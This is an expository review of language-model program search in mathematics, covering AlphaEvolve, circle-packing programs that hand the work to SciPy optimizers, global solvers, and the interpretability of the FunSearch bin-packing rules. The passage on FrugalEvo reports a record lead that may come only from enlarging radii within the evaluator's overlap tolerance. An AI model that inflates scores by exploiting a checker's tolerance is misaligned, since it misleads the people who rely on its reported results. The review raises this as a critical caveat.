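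### Surfaces that people had to simplify

The exchange between machines and mathematicians was less straightforward for Nikodym sets. For every point in space, a Nikodym set contains all the other points of some line through that point. Such sets have to be large, so mathematicians ask how many points can be left out. *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (Tao, 2025) describes how an answer developed for three or more dimensions.

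In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve removed the eight surfaces *z* = *x*^*i* *y*, for *i* from −4 to 4 excluding 0. Each surface has about *q*² points, where *q* is the number of values a coordinate can take. Deep Think had trouble analyzing these surfaces, but it suggested removing about 2 log *q* of them instead of eight, based on an argument it described as only heuristic. The mathematicians then noticed that deleting about 2*q*² log *q* points at random achieves the same result with a simple and rigorous proof, so at this stage the elaborate surfaces had no advantage.

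A human reader nevertheless used Deep Think's estimate to find a better choice of surfaces. About *q*² lines pass through any given point. If a typical line misses a removed surface with probability *δ*, it misses *k* surfaces with probability about *δ*^*k*. Some line through the point should then survive as long as *q*² × *δ*^*k* is larger than 1, so *k* can be as large as about 2 log *q* divided by log(1/*δ*). For complicated surfaces *δ* is close to 0.37, which gives the 2 log *q*. The reader saw that quadratic surfaces would be better, because a quadratic equation has no solution about half the time. With *δ* = 1/2, *k* rises to about 2.89 log *q*.

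Deep Think found a flaw in this plan. A quadratic equation usually has either no solution or two, so a line through a point on a removed surface usually meets that surface again. Tao got around the problem by putting some randomly chosen points back and repairing the few failures that remained. These changes, which did not come from any AI tool, reduce the 2.89 to 2.44 but allow a full proof. The 2.89 figure remains a conjecture. Tao wrote the final proof himself and says that the AI tools' partial results were instrumental in finding it. Removing surfaces was the useful idea, but it led to a theorem only after people replaced AlphaEvolve's surfaces with simpler ones.

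In two dimensions, AlphaEvolve left out only about *q* log *q* points without a hint. When the prompt mentioned that about *q*^1.5 points could be left out if *q* is a perfect square, AlphaEvolve eventually found several ways to do it. One of them seemed new, but the mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer pointed out that it was a special case of a known construction.

### General programs without a general idea

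A program can pass tests at many sizes without containing the principle the researchers hoped for. In Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the goal is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an *n* × *n* grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square. A simple arrangement uses 2*n* − 2 tiles, but if *n* is a perfect square the minimum is *n* + 2√*n* − 3. For *n* = 2025, that is 2,112 tiles instead of 4,048.

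The prompt asked for a method that works for every *n*, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of them. Some of its programs produced the tiling directly, while others, in the researchers' words, "stumbled upon a solution that works" without identifying the principle behind it. When the researchers ran one program on every *n*, its results were optimal for perfect squares and inconsistent for other *n*, as expected, since the best general method differs slightly from the one for perfect squares and the evaluator never rewarded the general method.

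Asking for readable code does not guarantee an analyzable method either. The researchers wanted short, fast, readable programs for the Thomson problem, which asks how to arrange electrons on a sphere to minimize their energy. Most of the resulting programs chose a reasonable starting arrangement and then refined it numerically. A reader can follow these steps, but predicting the energy for very large numbers of electrons is difficult because it depends on the arrangement the refinement reaches.

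Programs that work at every problem size can also score lower than solutions found for one size. The Kakeya needle problem asks how to slide *n* thin triangles along a line so that together they cover as little area as possible. The mathematician Uri Keich had given a rule, based on binary digits, for when *n* is a power of 2. Search mode beat Keich's rule at particular sizes within five to ten rounds, but most of its arrangements were visibly irregular. When the researchers asked for concise, human-readable programs that work at all sizes, the results fell short of Keich's, especially for large *n*. They improved only after the prompt suggested Keich's rule as a starting point. AlphaEvolve then extended the rule to other values of *n*. At first the extended rule did suddenly worse just above each power of 2, but further prompting reduced these losses.

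There is a similar trade-off for the Hardy–Littlewood inequality, where the best possible constant is known to be about 1.5675. Search mode reached 1.5080 through random changes and large-scale search. Generalizer mode reached only 1.5, but with a pattern simple enough to analyze completely. It uses *n* equal weights at positions 3, 6, 9 and so on, which gives exactly 3/2 − 1/(2*n*). The formula makes it obvious that adding weights will never take this pattern past 1.5. With hints from the literature, generalizer mode reached about 1.533, so the mode itself was not limited to 1.5.

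Reading a general program can also prevent a false conclusion that the scores alone would not rule out. One problem asks for a set of *N* numbers modulo a prime that has both few different sums and few different products. The larger of the two counts was known to be as low as about *N*^1.5, and for primes near a billion AlphaEvolve got slightly below that, which could easily have been mistaken for a better exponent. Deep Think analyzed the code, and the researchers then concluded that the method resembled a well-known older construction. The method's advantage comes from a term involving log log *N*, which is only about 2.3 at this size, and from small-scale effects that disappear as *N* grows.

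### Why fewer examples gave more general programs

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve generalized better when they showed it less data, a finding they describe as "less is more", whereas machine-learning systems usually generalize better with more. To get interpretable programs that worked at many sizes, they showed AlphaEvolve its previous best constructions only for small *n*. They used this approach for block stacking, the Olympiad problem and the Kakeya and Nikodym sets.

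There is good reason to expect such an effect, because a program can find the best construction for small *n* by brute-force search, which makes the examples reliable. Their patterns are also easier to spot. The overhangs 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8 suggest a rule, while the positions of 500 blocks as decimals mostly give a language model more numbers to copy or adjust. The evaluator can still test programs on large sizes, where copying the small answers does not help.

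The researchers base this finding on their experience over many runs. Their controlled comparisons tested other choices, such as the number of parallel processes and the language model, so it is hard to say how much the smaller set of examples contributed. The Olympiad programs also show that a smaller set does not always lead to a general principle.

Later work suggests that the form of a search program also matters. In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) divide the program into three parts, which create a starting arrangement, improve it, and disturb it by a chosen amount. A fixed loop written by people combines the parts. They evolved such a program to pack 11 hexagons into a larger one, and with more computing time the same program set records for 12, 15 and 16. The best program from a comparison run without the three-part structure produced overlapping hexagons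 when they tried it on 12.

Kravatskiy and colleagues argue that the division also makes programs easier to interpret and debug. They did not test this with a group of readers, but one expert understood the hexagon program well enough to improve it with three small changes, one of which replaced the numerical optimizer that the program called. The edited version matched or beat the best known packings of 14, 17 and 23 hexagons.

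## Programs that leave the work to an existing library

The expert added SLSQP to Kravatskiy and colleagues' hexagon program. SLSQP is a general-purpose optimizer from SciPy, the standard Python library for scientific computing. It can improve a numerical solution to almost any problem and contains nothing about hexagons. Many winning programs call an optimizer like this. They can be readable but still opaque, because much of the work of finding the answer happens in library code that existed before the search began.

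### Twenty-six circles in a square

The usual test case is to pack 26 circles of any size into a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.635, which is the baseline for later systems.

A simple packing gets fairly close. A 5 × 5 grid of circles with radius 0.1 has radii that sum to 2.5, and a 26th circle with a radius of about 0.041 fits into the gap between four neighbors, for a total of 2.541. A better packing needs circles of different sizes and a less regular arrangement. A solution has 78 numbers, because each circle needs two coordinates and a radius. These numbers must satisfy 104 conditions that keep the circles inside the four walls and 325 that keep each pair from overlapping.

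### What SLSQP does

SLSQP (sequential least squares programming) starts from a guess and improves it in steps. At each step, it calculates how the sum of the radii and every condition would change if each of the numbers changed slightly. It uses these slopes to build a simplified problem in which the conditions are linear and the quantity to optimize is at most quadratic. It solves this problem, moves all or part of the way to that solution, and recalculates the slopes. It stops when the slopes show no further gain.

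For example, suppose two circles of radius 0.25 have centers at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75). Each touches two walls, and a gap of about 0.207 separates them. If both coordinates of each center move toward the middle by *t*, each radius can grow by *t*. The gap shrinks by about 4.83*t*, because the circles grow as they approach each other, so it closes when *t* is about 0.043. At that point, the sum of the radii has risen from 0.5 to about 0.586, the largest possible for two circles.

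Now suppose the two circles start side by side, at (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5), again with radius 0.25. They touch each other and the walls. Sliding one up and the other down would make room, but when the centers are exactly level, the rate at which this increases the distance between them is zero. SLSQP therefore stops with the radii summing to 0.5. A tiny random shift in the starting positions would let it continue. With 26 circles, there are many more arrangements at which it can stop too early, and the result depends heavily on the starting positions.

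### What the evolved code adds

The evolved part of a packing program mostly supplies the starting layout, the constraints and the restarts. *SeaEvo* (2026) prints its best program for a closely related task, packing 21 circles in a rectangle of variable width. The program shuffles the points of a 5 × 5 grid, keeps 21 of them, and gives each a radius of 0.05. It then defines the wall and overlap constraints and calls the SLSQP optimizer, and repeats this for several random seeds.

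Programs from other searches start from different layouts. The best program in *EvoX* (2026) takes a hexagonal lattice and refines it with SLSQP. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* found a program for the 26 circles that begins with a spiral, improves it with gradient-based optimization, and uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to escape a dead end. The published totals for these systems agree to about five decimal places, so neither starting layout explains much about why that total is possible.

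Sometimes the optimizer beats a record before the language model has contributed anything. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* reports ten circle-packing records, but the starting program had already beaten all ten old ones. It used many random starts, a general-purpose optimizer called L-BFGS-B, and linear programming, a standard method for problems in which every relation is linear. Over the twelve test sizes, its total was about 3.5% above the old records, and the language model's changes then added about 1%.

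Some of those changes were ideas about packings. One removed weakly placed circles, let the others settle, and put the removed circles into the new holes. Another replaced SLSQP with a solver written for circles in contact. A reader could use the first idea in other packing problems, but it appeared in the twelfth round, when improvements had become very small.

### The moment a program first calls SciPy

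In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) read the code from individual runs to find out why some stalled. On the 26-circle problem, they ran the same simple search ten times with Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. Each run called the model 512 times, always asking it to change the best program so far, and kept a new program only if it scored higher. A score of 1 corresponds to AlphaEvolve's 2.635.

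The model wrote two families of programs. One placed equal circles in rows of, for example, 6, 5, 6, 5 and 4. These programs never exceeded about 0.89, because equal circles waste space in the corners and at the ends of rows. The other family used similar rows as a starting guess and called SLSQP or a related SciPy routine to adjust the centers and radii. These programs reached about 1.

In one run, the first SciPy program appeared at generation 13 and raised the score from 0.558 to 0.840. Eleven generations later the score was 0.998. Another run kept rewriting its rows for 437 generations and spent the last 110 of them stuck at 0.822. At generation 438 the model wrote a program that called SciPy, and the score jumped to 0.983. The program had mainly gained access to an optimizer, although the jump looks like a breakthrough in packing circles on a graph of scores.

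The contrast would be smaller with better hand-built layouts, since the jumps are partly due to how weak this model's own constructions were. The 5 × 5 grid with one small extra circle scores 0.964, well above any of the row programs.

The prompt, taken from OpenEvolve, discouraged the use of an optimizer by telling the model to write an explicit constructor rather than an iterative search. But the evaluator scored only the packing, so the model could ignore this advice without penalty. ShinkaEvolve's prompt for the same task suggested SciPy's optimization module. With Qwen3-8B, ShinkaEvolve averaged 0.9986 and OpenEvolve averaged 0.828.

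Xing and colleagues suspect that the hint explains ShinkaEvolve's strong result. Their simple search averaged 0.9985 with OpenEvolve's prompt, because the model eventually tried SciPy without the hint. But the simple search needed 152 generations to reliably pass 0.95, while ShinkaEvolve needed 45.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests the hint more directly by running ShinkaEvolve with two different prompts and keeping everything else the same. The usual prompt recommends SciPy, names SLSQP and gives other expert advice about circle packing. All three runs with this prompt reached ShinkaEvolve's published result, compared with one of three runs with a prompt that contained very little expert advice. Three runs per prompt are too few for a precise comparison, and the test does not separate the effect of the SciPy hint from that of the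 other advice.

### A hand-built layout that beat the optimizer

Calling SciPy did not always help. Xing and colleagues also used a task in which 16 points must be placed in the plane so that the shortest distance between any two is as large as possible relative to the longest. Three of ten runs scored 0.960 with a layout that needs no optimizer. It has 5 points evenly spaced on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one.

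If the inner circle has radius 1, the outer one has radius 1 + 2 sin 36°, or about 2.176. The gap between the circles equals the distance between neighbors on the inner circle, which is 2 sin 36°, or about 1.176. A smaller outer circle would bring some points closer together than the inner neighbors, and a larger one would increase the longest distance for no benefit.

Six runs settled on SciPy programs and finished with scores between 0.58 and 0.95. One of these reached 0.675 at generation 8 and did not improve in the remaining 504 generations. Its optimizer had spread out most of the points but left one pair too close together, and the score depends only on the closest pair.

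The result is stronger evidence about these particular programs than about optimizers in general. In the same search, the larger Qwen3-14B averaged 0.982, which is better than the two circles of points. With Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 models, every method that Gideoni and colleagues tested matched AlphaEvolve on this task. Xing and colleagues used only models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and acknowledge that they did not test the most capable commercial ones. Still, the layout of 5 and 11 points gives a reader a formula and a reason for it, though it loses 4% of the score.

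Their third task shows that the code around a library call can matter greatly. The goal is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest of the 165 triangles they form is as large as possible. The best run they describe reached 0.951 by calling SLSQP from 100 starting positions. Its program replaced the smallest area with a smooth approximation, because the slope of the true minimum changes abruptly when a different triangle becomes the smallest, which makes it a poor guide for the search. The program also treated the container's edges as hard constraints.

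A less successful run used another SciPy optimizer and subtracted a fixed penalty for every point outside the container. A fixed penalty doesn't indicate which direction would bring a point back inside. Of the next 466 programs, 465 returned invalid layouts, and the run stayed at 0.264. Both runs used SciPy for the search, so they differed mainly in how they formulated the problem.

### Doing without the evolution

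A complicated program search may not be necessary if the main step is to hand the problem to a suitable optimizer. Gideoni and colleagues tested two very simple alternatives. The first asks a language model for many programs independently and keeps the best. The second works in batches and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. On the 26 circles, independent sampling reached 2.632 and the batch method 2.63590, compared with 2.63598 for ShinkaEvolve. The batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because of cost, so the ranking is uncertain, but the simple methods clearly came close. This would be expected if the language model has already learned to write a rough layout and follow it with an optimizer.

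On another of the nine problems, an inequality from analysis, they changed the formulation so that the programs could search a larger class of functions. All the methods then improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482. AlphaEvolve had improved it only from 0.3523 to 0.3521 with the old formulation. The larger gain came from a person restating the problem, and a reader can study that restatement without looking at any evolved code.

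### Stating the problem and running a solver

Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, left out the language model altogether. They wrote the circle problem as an optimization model. It maximizes the sum of the radii, keeps each circle inside the walls, and requires for each pair of circles *i* and *j* that

(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)² + (*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)² ≥ (*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ)²

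They gave such models to two unmodified programs, the commercial FICO Xpress and the open-source SCIP. These global solvers divide the possible positions and sizes into regions and calculate an upper limit on the total for any packing in each region. They discard a region if its limit is below the best total found so far. Discarding every region proves that the best packing found is optimal.

For 32 circles in a square, the solvers reached 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. They also slightly improved AlphaEvolve's result for the 16 points and fitted 11 hexagons into a hexagon with side 3.92485, compared with AlphaEvolve's 3.93010. Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Xpress, so they have an interest in the comparison, but anyone can check the packings.

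A direct model is also easy to change. Berthold and colleagues replaced the square's fixed width with another unknown, which allowed any rectangle with the same perimeter. The solvers then packed 26 circles with a total of 2.63930, a record for that version. Custom heuristics, by contrast, often need major rewriting when the problem changes, according to an article from INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research.

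Evolved programs have nevertheless improved on some of the solvers' results. Kravatskiy and colleagues' program reduced the side length for 11 hexagons to 3.9245 and for 16 hexagons from 4.5279 to 4.5275. Berthold and colleagues themselves regard language models and solvers as complementary.

The solvers did not prove their circle packings optimal. In a later paper, *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, the same group (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) explains that the upper bounds the solvers calculate are far too high. For 26 circles, the bound on the sum of the radii typically starts at 13, as if every circle could have radius 1/2. A short argument gives a much lower bound. The circles' total area is at most 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so the sum cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.877. This is still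 9% above the sum for the best known packing.

Some of the models in that paper took real mathematical work. To pack equal circles into an ellipse of the smallest possible area, the researchers needed algebraic conditions for a circle to lie inside an ellipse, which they derived from the S-lemma, a theorem about pairs of quadratic functions. The solvers then found better packings for 9 and 15 circles. A reader can learn the conditions and use them elsewhere without knowing how the solvers work.

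### Gains from the evaluator's tolerance

The best totals for 26 circles now differ so little that the evaluator's rounding rules matter. Because computers store most numbers only approximately, evaluators often accept a tiny overlap between circles. In *FrugalEvo*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a total of 2.635996, compared with at most 2.635983 for the other systems they ran. Their program shifts circles in a five-row layout, calls SLSQP, and uses linear programming to find the best radii for the resulting centers. It then enlarges the radii slightly, within the evaluator's tolerance.

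| Method | Sum of radii |
|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid and one small circle | 2.541 |
| Independent samples from a language model | 2.632 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586 |
| Batches of samples | 2.63590 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598 |
| FrugalEvo | 2.635996 |

If an evaluator accepts overlaps of up to a millionth, every radius can grow by half a millionth, which adds 0.000013 to the sum of the 26 radii. This equals FrugalEvo's lead over its rivals, so the lead may not reflect a better arrangement.

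Berthold and colleagues point out that solvers can exploit tolerances too. They therefore tightened the conditions in their models and adjusted the finished packings until every original condition held in ordinary computer arithmetic with no tolerance.

### Naming a concept and delegating a search

A programmer might object that it is unfair to call a program opaque because it uses SciPy, since all good code uses libraries. Replacing a call to `sort` with thirty lines of sorting code would make a program harder to understand.

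The objection holds for calls like `sort`, which name a concept. A list of numbers has only one sorted order, so a reader knows what the call returns without knowing how it works, and any correct sorting routine could replace it. The same is true of a call that computes the determinant of a square matrix, which is zero exactly when the rows are linearly dependent. A reader who knows this property can use it to explain the rest of the program.

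A program that calls SLSQP leaves the search to the library. It specifies what to maximize and where to start, but a reader cannot tell from these what the answer will look like. With two circles, one starting point led to 0.5 and another to 0.586. Unlike the choice between two correct sorting routines, the choice of optimization routine can also affect the answer, which is why the expert switched routines in the hexagon program.

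A perfect global solver is a harder case, because its best total would not depend on the start or the routine. One could then say that a call to it refers to a concept, the best packing of 26 circles, but this concept only restates the question. Mathematicians know many facts about determinants that help them reason about a matrix, whereas the phrase "best packing" contains no information about how large the circles are or which of them touch.

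Linear programming falls in between. Once the centers are fixed, it reliably finds the largest possible sum of radii. The call has a definite meaning, and the rest of the program still has to choose the centers, which is harder. The important question is therefore how much of the original problem the call solves. Mathematicians face a similar choice in computer-checked proofs, where a step can cite a theorem or run a command that searches for a proof.

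One way to judge a program is to remove the library call and see what a reader can still learn from the rest. Without SLSQP, a typical program for the 26 circles contains a rough layout and the rules of the problem, which the reader already had. The successful program for 11 points in a triangle still contains the smooth approximation to the smallest area, a trick that works in other problems. The ellipse model still contains its conditions for a circle to lie inside an ellipse. The layout of 5 and 11 points didn't use an optimizer, so it loses nothing.

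This test covers what people can learn from a program, not what they might learn from the packing itself. Someone who only needs a good packing should use the optimizer. Packings can be informative too. When Berthold and colleagues examined their new packing of 15 circles in an ellipse, they found that it was symmetric about the ellipse's long axis. They also found that two of the circles do not touch the ellipse and can move without requiring a larger one, so infinitely many packings are equally good.

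## Readable rules that experts could not explain: the bin packing heuristics

FunSearch also evolved short rules for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible. These rules call no optimizer, so every step of each decision is in the code. In a 2025 study (revised June 2026), Herrmann and Pallez analyzed two of these rules and a later one from another system. They could explain the most successful of the three only after watching it pack tens of thousands of items.

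### Packing items that arrive one at a time

In the online version of the problem, each item must go into a bin as soon as it arrives, before anyone knows the sizes of later items. As in the cap set search, a priority function can choose the bin. It scores every bin with enough room, using the size of the new item and the free space in each bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. An empty bin is always available and is scored in the same way.

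The standard rule, BestFit, chooses the fullest bin that has room. FirstFit chooses the earliest one in the list, and WorstFit chooses the emptiest bin already in use. Romera-Paredes and colleagues started FunSearch from BestFit and ran it on two kinds of artificial data. In the uniform data, bins hold 150 units and item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. In the Weibull data, bins hold 100 units and item sizes follow a Weibull distribution that is roughly bell-shaped, with an average of about 40. They chose this distribution because it resembles many real scheduling workloads.

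Suppose an item of size 50 arrives in the uniform data, and the two bins in use have 60 and 75 units free. BestFit puts the item in the bin with 60 free and leaves a gap of 10, which no item can fill because the smallest is 20. FunSearch's rule, known as c12, puts it in the other bin and leaves a gap of 25. About one item in 14 measures between 20 and 25 and would fit that gap. The bin with 60 free also stays open for an item between 53 and 60, which would fill it almost completely.

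Romera-Paredes and colleagues described this general strategy when they published the rules. They observed that several of the rules put an item in the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise leave a larger space, which avoids small gaps that are unlikely to be filled. Herrmann and Pallez wanted to know exactly what each rule does, why that beats BestFit, and how much of this a reader can learn from the code.

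### c12: ten tests and two thresholds

c12 is a list of ten tests on the space that would remain in a bin after adding the item:

| Space left | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

The finely graded scores from 0.9 to 0.98 have no effect on c12's decisions. No item is larger than 100, so an empty bin always has at least 50 units left after taking one and gets a higher score, 0.99. c12 therefore never uses a bin that would have between 8 and 21 units left. Herrmann and Pallez point out that removing ten lines of the program, which contain five of its ten tests, would not change any decision.

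If a bin would have at most 7 units left, c12 uses one with a tight fit. Otherwise it uses the first bin in the list that would have at least 22 units left. In the example, the bin left with 25 units ties with the empty bin at 0.99, and c12 chooses it because it comes earlier. Herrmann and Pallez wrote a cleaner version that applies BestFit to gaps of up to 7 and FirstFit to gaps above 21. Over 1,000 sequences of 500 items, both c12 and the cleaner version beat BestFit by an average of 2.0%.

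They explain the gain by two properties of the data. No item is smaller than 20, so a bin with less than 20 units free can take no more items, and it is better to close bins only when they are nearly full. There must also be many items, because a bin left open is useful only if a suitable item arrives later. Their experiments support the second condition, since BestFit does better on average when there are fewer than 90 items.

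A rough calculation shows why short sequences are a problem. The average item measures 60, so 90 items need at least 36 bins, and a 2% saving is less than one bin. A couple of half-empty bins at the end can easily cancel that gain. The sequences used to evolve c12 had only 120 items. On the standard test set of that length, c12 used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and BestFit used 5.81% more. On the set with the longest sequences, c12 used 2.47% more and BestFit 4.94% more.

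### c14: a score that depends on the neighboring bin

FunSearch's rule for the Weibull data is shorter than c12 and gives much better results. For 100,000 items, which need roughly 40,000 bins, Romera-Paredes and colleagues report an excess of 0.03% over the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for BestFit. That is a difference between about 12 extra bins and about 1,500. Here is the rule, known as c14, with shorter variable names:

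```
def c14(s, free):
    score = (free - max(free))**2 / s + free**2 / s**2 + free**2 / s**3
    score[free > s] *= -1
    score[1:] -= score[:-1]
    return score
```

The first line of the calculation gives every bin the value

(*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³

where *s* is the size of the item, *b* is the free space in the bin and *c* is the capacity. For an item of 40, a bin with 50 units free gets 64.1, one with 70 free gets 25.6, and an empty bin gets 6.4. The first term supplies 62.5 of the 64.1, so the value mainly measures how full the bin is. The code gives no reason for the other two terms.

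The next line reverses the sign of the score for every bin except one that the item would fill exactly. If the program stopped there, it would choose a perfect fit when one existed and otherwise almost always open a new bin, because the empty bin would have the least negative score.

The last step prevents this in a strange way. It subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. The position of a bin in the list has nothing to do with how well the item fits, yet it can change the decision. Suppose the item measures 40, and the bins in use have 50 and 70 units free:

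| | 50 free | 70 free | Empty bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the subtraction | −64.1 | −25.6 | −6.4 |
| After it, if the bin with 50 free comes first | −64.1 | 38.5 | 19.2 |
| After it, if the bin with 70 free comes first | −38.5 | −25.6 | 57.7 |

In one order c14 uses the bin with 70 units free, and in the other it opens a new bin, although the item and the free spaces are the same.

Herrmann and Pallez think that reading the code is enough only up to this subtraction. They noticed that a bin gets a high score if it is fairly empty and the one before it is fairly full, which suggested a resemblance to WorstFit. They ran c14 and WorstFit on 50,000 items and compared every decision. When both put an item into a bin already in use, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit would have used an existing one.

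They then measured how much space WorstFit would have left in those cases and found that it was generally less than about 20 units. This gave them a working description of c14. It uses a perfect fit if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the emptiest bin already in use if more than about 20 units would remain, and opens a new bin if not.

The number 20 does not appear in the code, which contains only small exponents, a sign change and list positions. The threshold seems to arise from how the formula interacts with the bins that accumulate during packing. It makes sense for this data because only 8.4% of the items are smaller than 20, so a smaller gap would probably stay empty for a long time.

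The description is also only approximate. In the example, following it would mean picking the bin with 70 units free in either order, while c14 picks that bin in only one. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that the difference is not negligible. They needed several rounds of experiments and report only those that worked. In their view, they studied c14 much as they would have if they could not see its code.

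### EoH: a rule that came with a description

*Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) presents a search that keeps a plain-language description beside each program. The language model first describes its idea in a few sentences and then writes the code, and later prompts include both. The descriptions helped the search. In three runs on the Weibull data, the best rules used on average 0.66% more bins than the minimum, compared with 2.57% more when the search used code alone.

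The best-known rule from this system is called EoH, like the system itself, and came from about 2,000 calls to GPT-3.5. If *g* is the space left in a bin after adding the item, its score is

*b*/((*e*^*g* + 0.7)*e*^*g*) + *s*√*g*/*b* + 0.3

with another 0.5 if *b* is more than four times *s*. Liu and colleagues describe the rule as a hybrid of the remaining capacity, an exponential term, a square root term and their combinations. This lists the ingredients without saying why adding them together should save bins.

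Herrmann and Pallez find EoH less opaque than c14, because each score depends only on the item and the bin, but still hard to explain. Some algebra does reveal what it does. The exponential term matters only for very tight fits. For an item of 40, it is 23.5 if the fit is perfect, 4.4 if one unit remains and 0.7 if two remain. For larger gaps, the square root term decides. It has the same value for an empty bin as for a bin with a gap of

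*s*²/(*c* − *s*)

and it is higher for gaps in between. With *s* = 40 and *c* = 100, this gap is 1,600/60, or about 27. EoH therefore puts the item into a used bin if 0 or 1 units would remain, or at least 27, and opens a new bin if the only choices would leave between 2 and 26. For an item of 30 the lower limit drops to 13. For items of 50 or more, EoH uses an old bin only for a nearly perfect fit.

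EoH's code determines its thresholds, but a reader has to solve an equation to find them. The equation does not show why the lower limit should rise so steeply with item size. The extra 0.5 can apply only to items smaller than 25, because a bin never has more than 100 units free.

### One strategy with two adjustable numbers

Herrmann and Pallez concluded that all three rules rely on the same strategy, which they wrote as a rule with two thresholds, *a* and *b* (here *b* no longer means free space):

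1. If the item would leave at most *a* units in some bin, use the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a bin that would have at least about *b* units left.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

A standard rule makes the choice in the second step, which gives three versions called ab-FirstFit, ab-BestFit and ab-WorstFit. They tried many pairs of thresholds and compared the best with the evolved rules over 1,000 sequences:

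| Data | Rule | *a* | *b* | Average gain over BestFit | Average gain over evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | ab-FirstFit | 5 | 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% over c12 |
| Weibull | ab-WorstFit | 1 | 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% over c14, 0.15% over EoH |

The new rule's gains over c14 and EoH are too small to matter much in practice. It is useful mainly because people can explain and adjust it. Several nearby pairs of thresholds perform about equally well, and all the experiments, including the tuning, take a few minutes on a laptop.

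The thresholds can also come directly from the data, without a search. In *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, a talk given before the paper, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) proposed setting *a* to a third of the smallest item size and *b* to one more than the smallest size. If the smallest item is 20, this gives about 7 and 21, the same thresholds as in c12. If it is 30, it gives 10 and 31. The reason for *b* is obvious, since a gap slightly larger than the smallest item can still hold something. For other Weibull distributions, they set the threshold so that 8.4% of the items are smaller. The heuristic c14 cannot be adjusted this way because it has no threshold.

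### Where the rules stop working

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested five evolved rules, including these three, and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 packing problems from 12 collections. Most had item sizes or capacities unlike those used to evolve the rules. BestFit ranked first overall and c12 second. EoH finished near the bottom, and c14 came last on every collection. On average, c14 used 113% more bins than a simple lower bound, compared with about 6% for BestFit.

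c12's high rank says little about the strategy it learned. In nine of the 12 collections, bins hold at least 1,000 units, and in one they hold up to 1.5 million. With such large bins, most choices leave more than 21 units, so c12 usually behaves like FirstFit, which is a good general rule. A reader who knows the two thresholds can predict this without running the program. c14's code gives no comparable warning of its failure.

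c14 can also fail much closer to its original setting. Liu and colleagues kept the Weibull item sizes but increased the capacity from 100 to 500. With 1,000 items, c14's excess over the minimum was 6.75%, worse than BestFit's 4.50%, while EoH's was only 2.13%. With 5,000 items c14 was ahead of BestFit again, at 1.47% against 3.91%. When Herrmann and Pallez tried a Weibull distribution with larger and more similar items, c14 did so badly that its results did not fit on their graph.

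The plain-language descriptions do not seem to have made EoH more general. Sim and colleagues also tested a rule called EoC, which Liu's group had evolved from code alone. EoC did worse than EoH in Liu's tests but ranked fourth in the larger benchmark, well above EoH. With only one rule of each kind to compare, this difference could easily be chance.

Sim and colleagues also tested whether better constants would help. They used irace, an automatic tuning tool, to adjust the numbers in each rule on five problems of the type used to evolve it. After tuning, c12 performed 2.5% worse over the whole benchmark. On the longest uniform sequences, its excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly above BestFit's. Sim and colleagues suggest that the evolved rules are too specialized for tuning to fix.

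Herrmann and Pallez show that this is true of the programs but not of the strategy. When they expressed the strategy with two thresholds, they could tune it successfully for other uniform and Weibull distributions. irace may have failed on c12 because it had to set ten thresholds, most of which had little or no effect, and had only five short examples to learn from.

The comparison on new distributions favors the ab-heuristics, because Herrmann and Pallez chose new thresholds for each distribution but left the evolved rules unchanged. They acknowledge that their rule with fixed thresholds is as specialized as c12. The rule also does poorly on short sequences, although on the Weibull data it reaches good performance much sooner than c14. It would also waste space if every item were much smaller than *b*, because it would stop filling each bin when about *b* units remained. With a capacity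 of 150 and *b* = 24, it would fill only 126 units per bin and use up to 19% more bins than necessary.

### Whether the rules were a discovery

Herrmann and Pallez conclude that the bin packing results do not show that a language model made a mathematical discovery. They argue that the useful pattern was not explicit in the code, and that people had to find it through experiments. Their criticism covers only the bin packing results, not the cap set results.

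Herrmann and Pallez also argue that FunSearch did not solve an established open problem here. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the distributions well studied, but Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on uniform item sizes with a minimum above zero, or on Weibull sizes that the rule could exploit. They think the most plausible explanation is that nobody considered these cases important.

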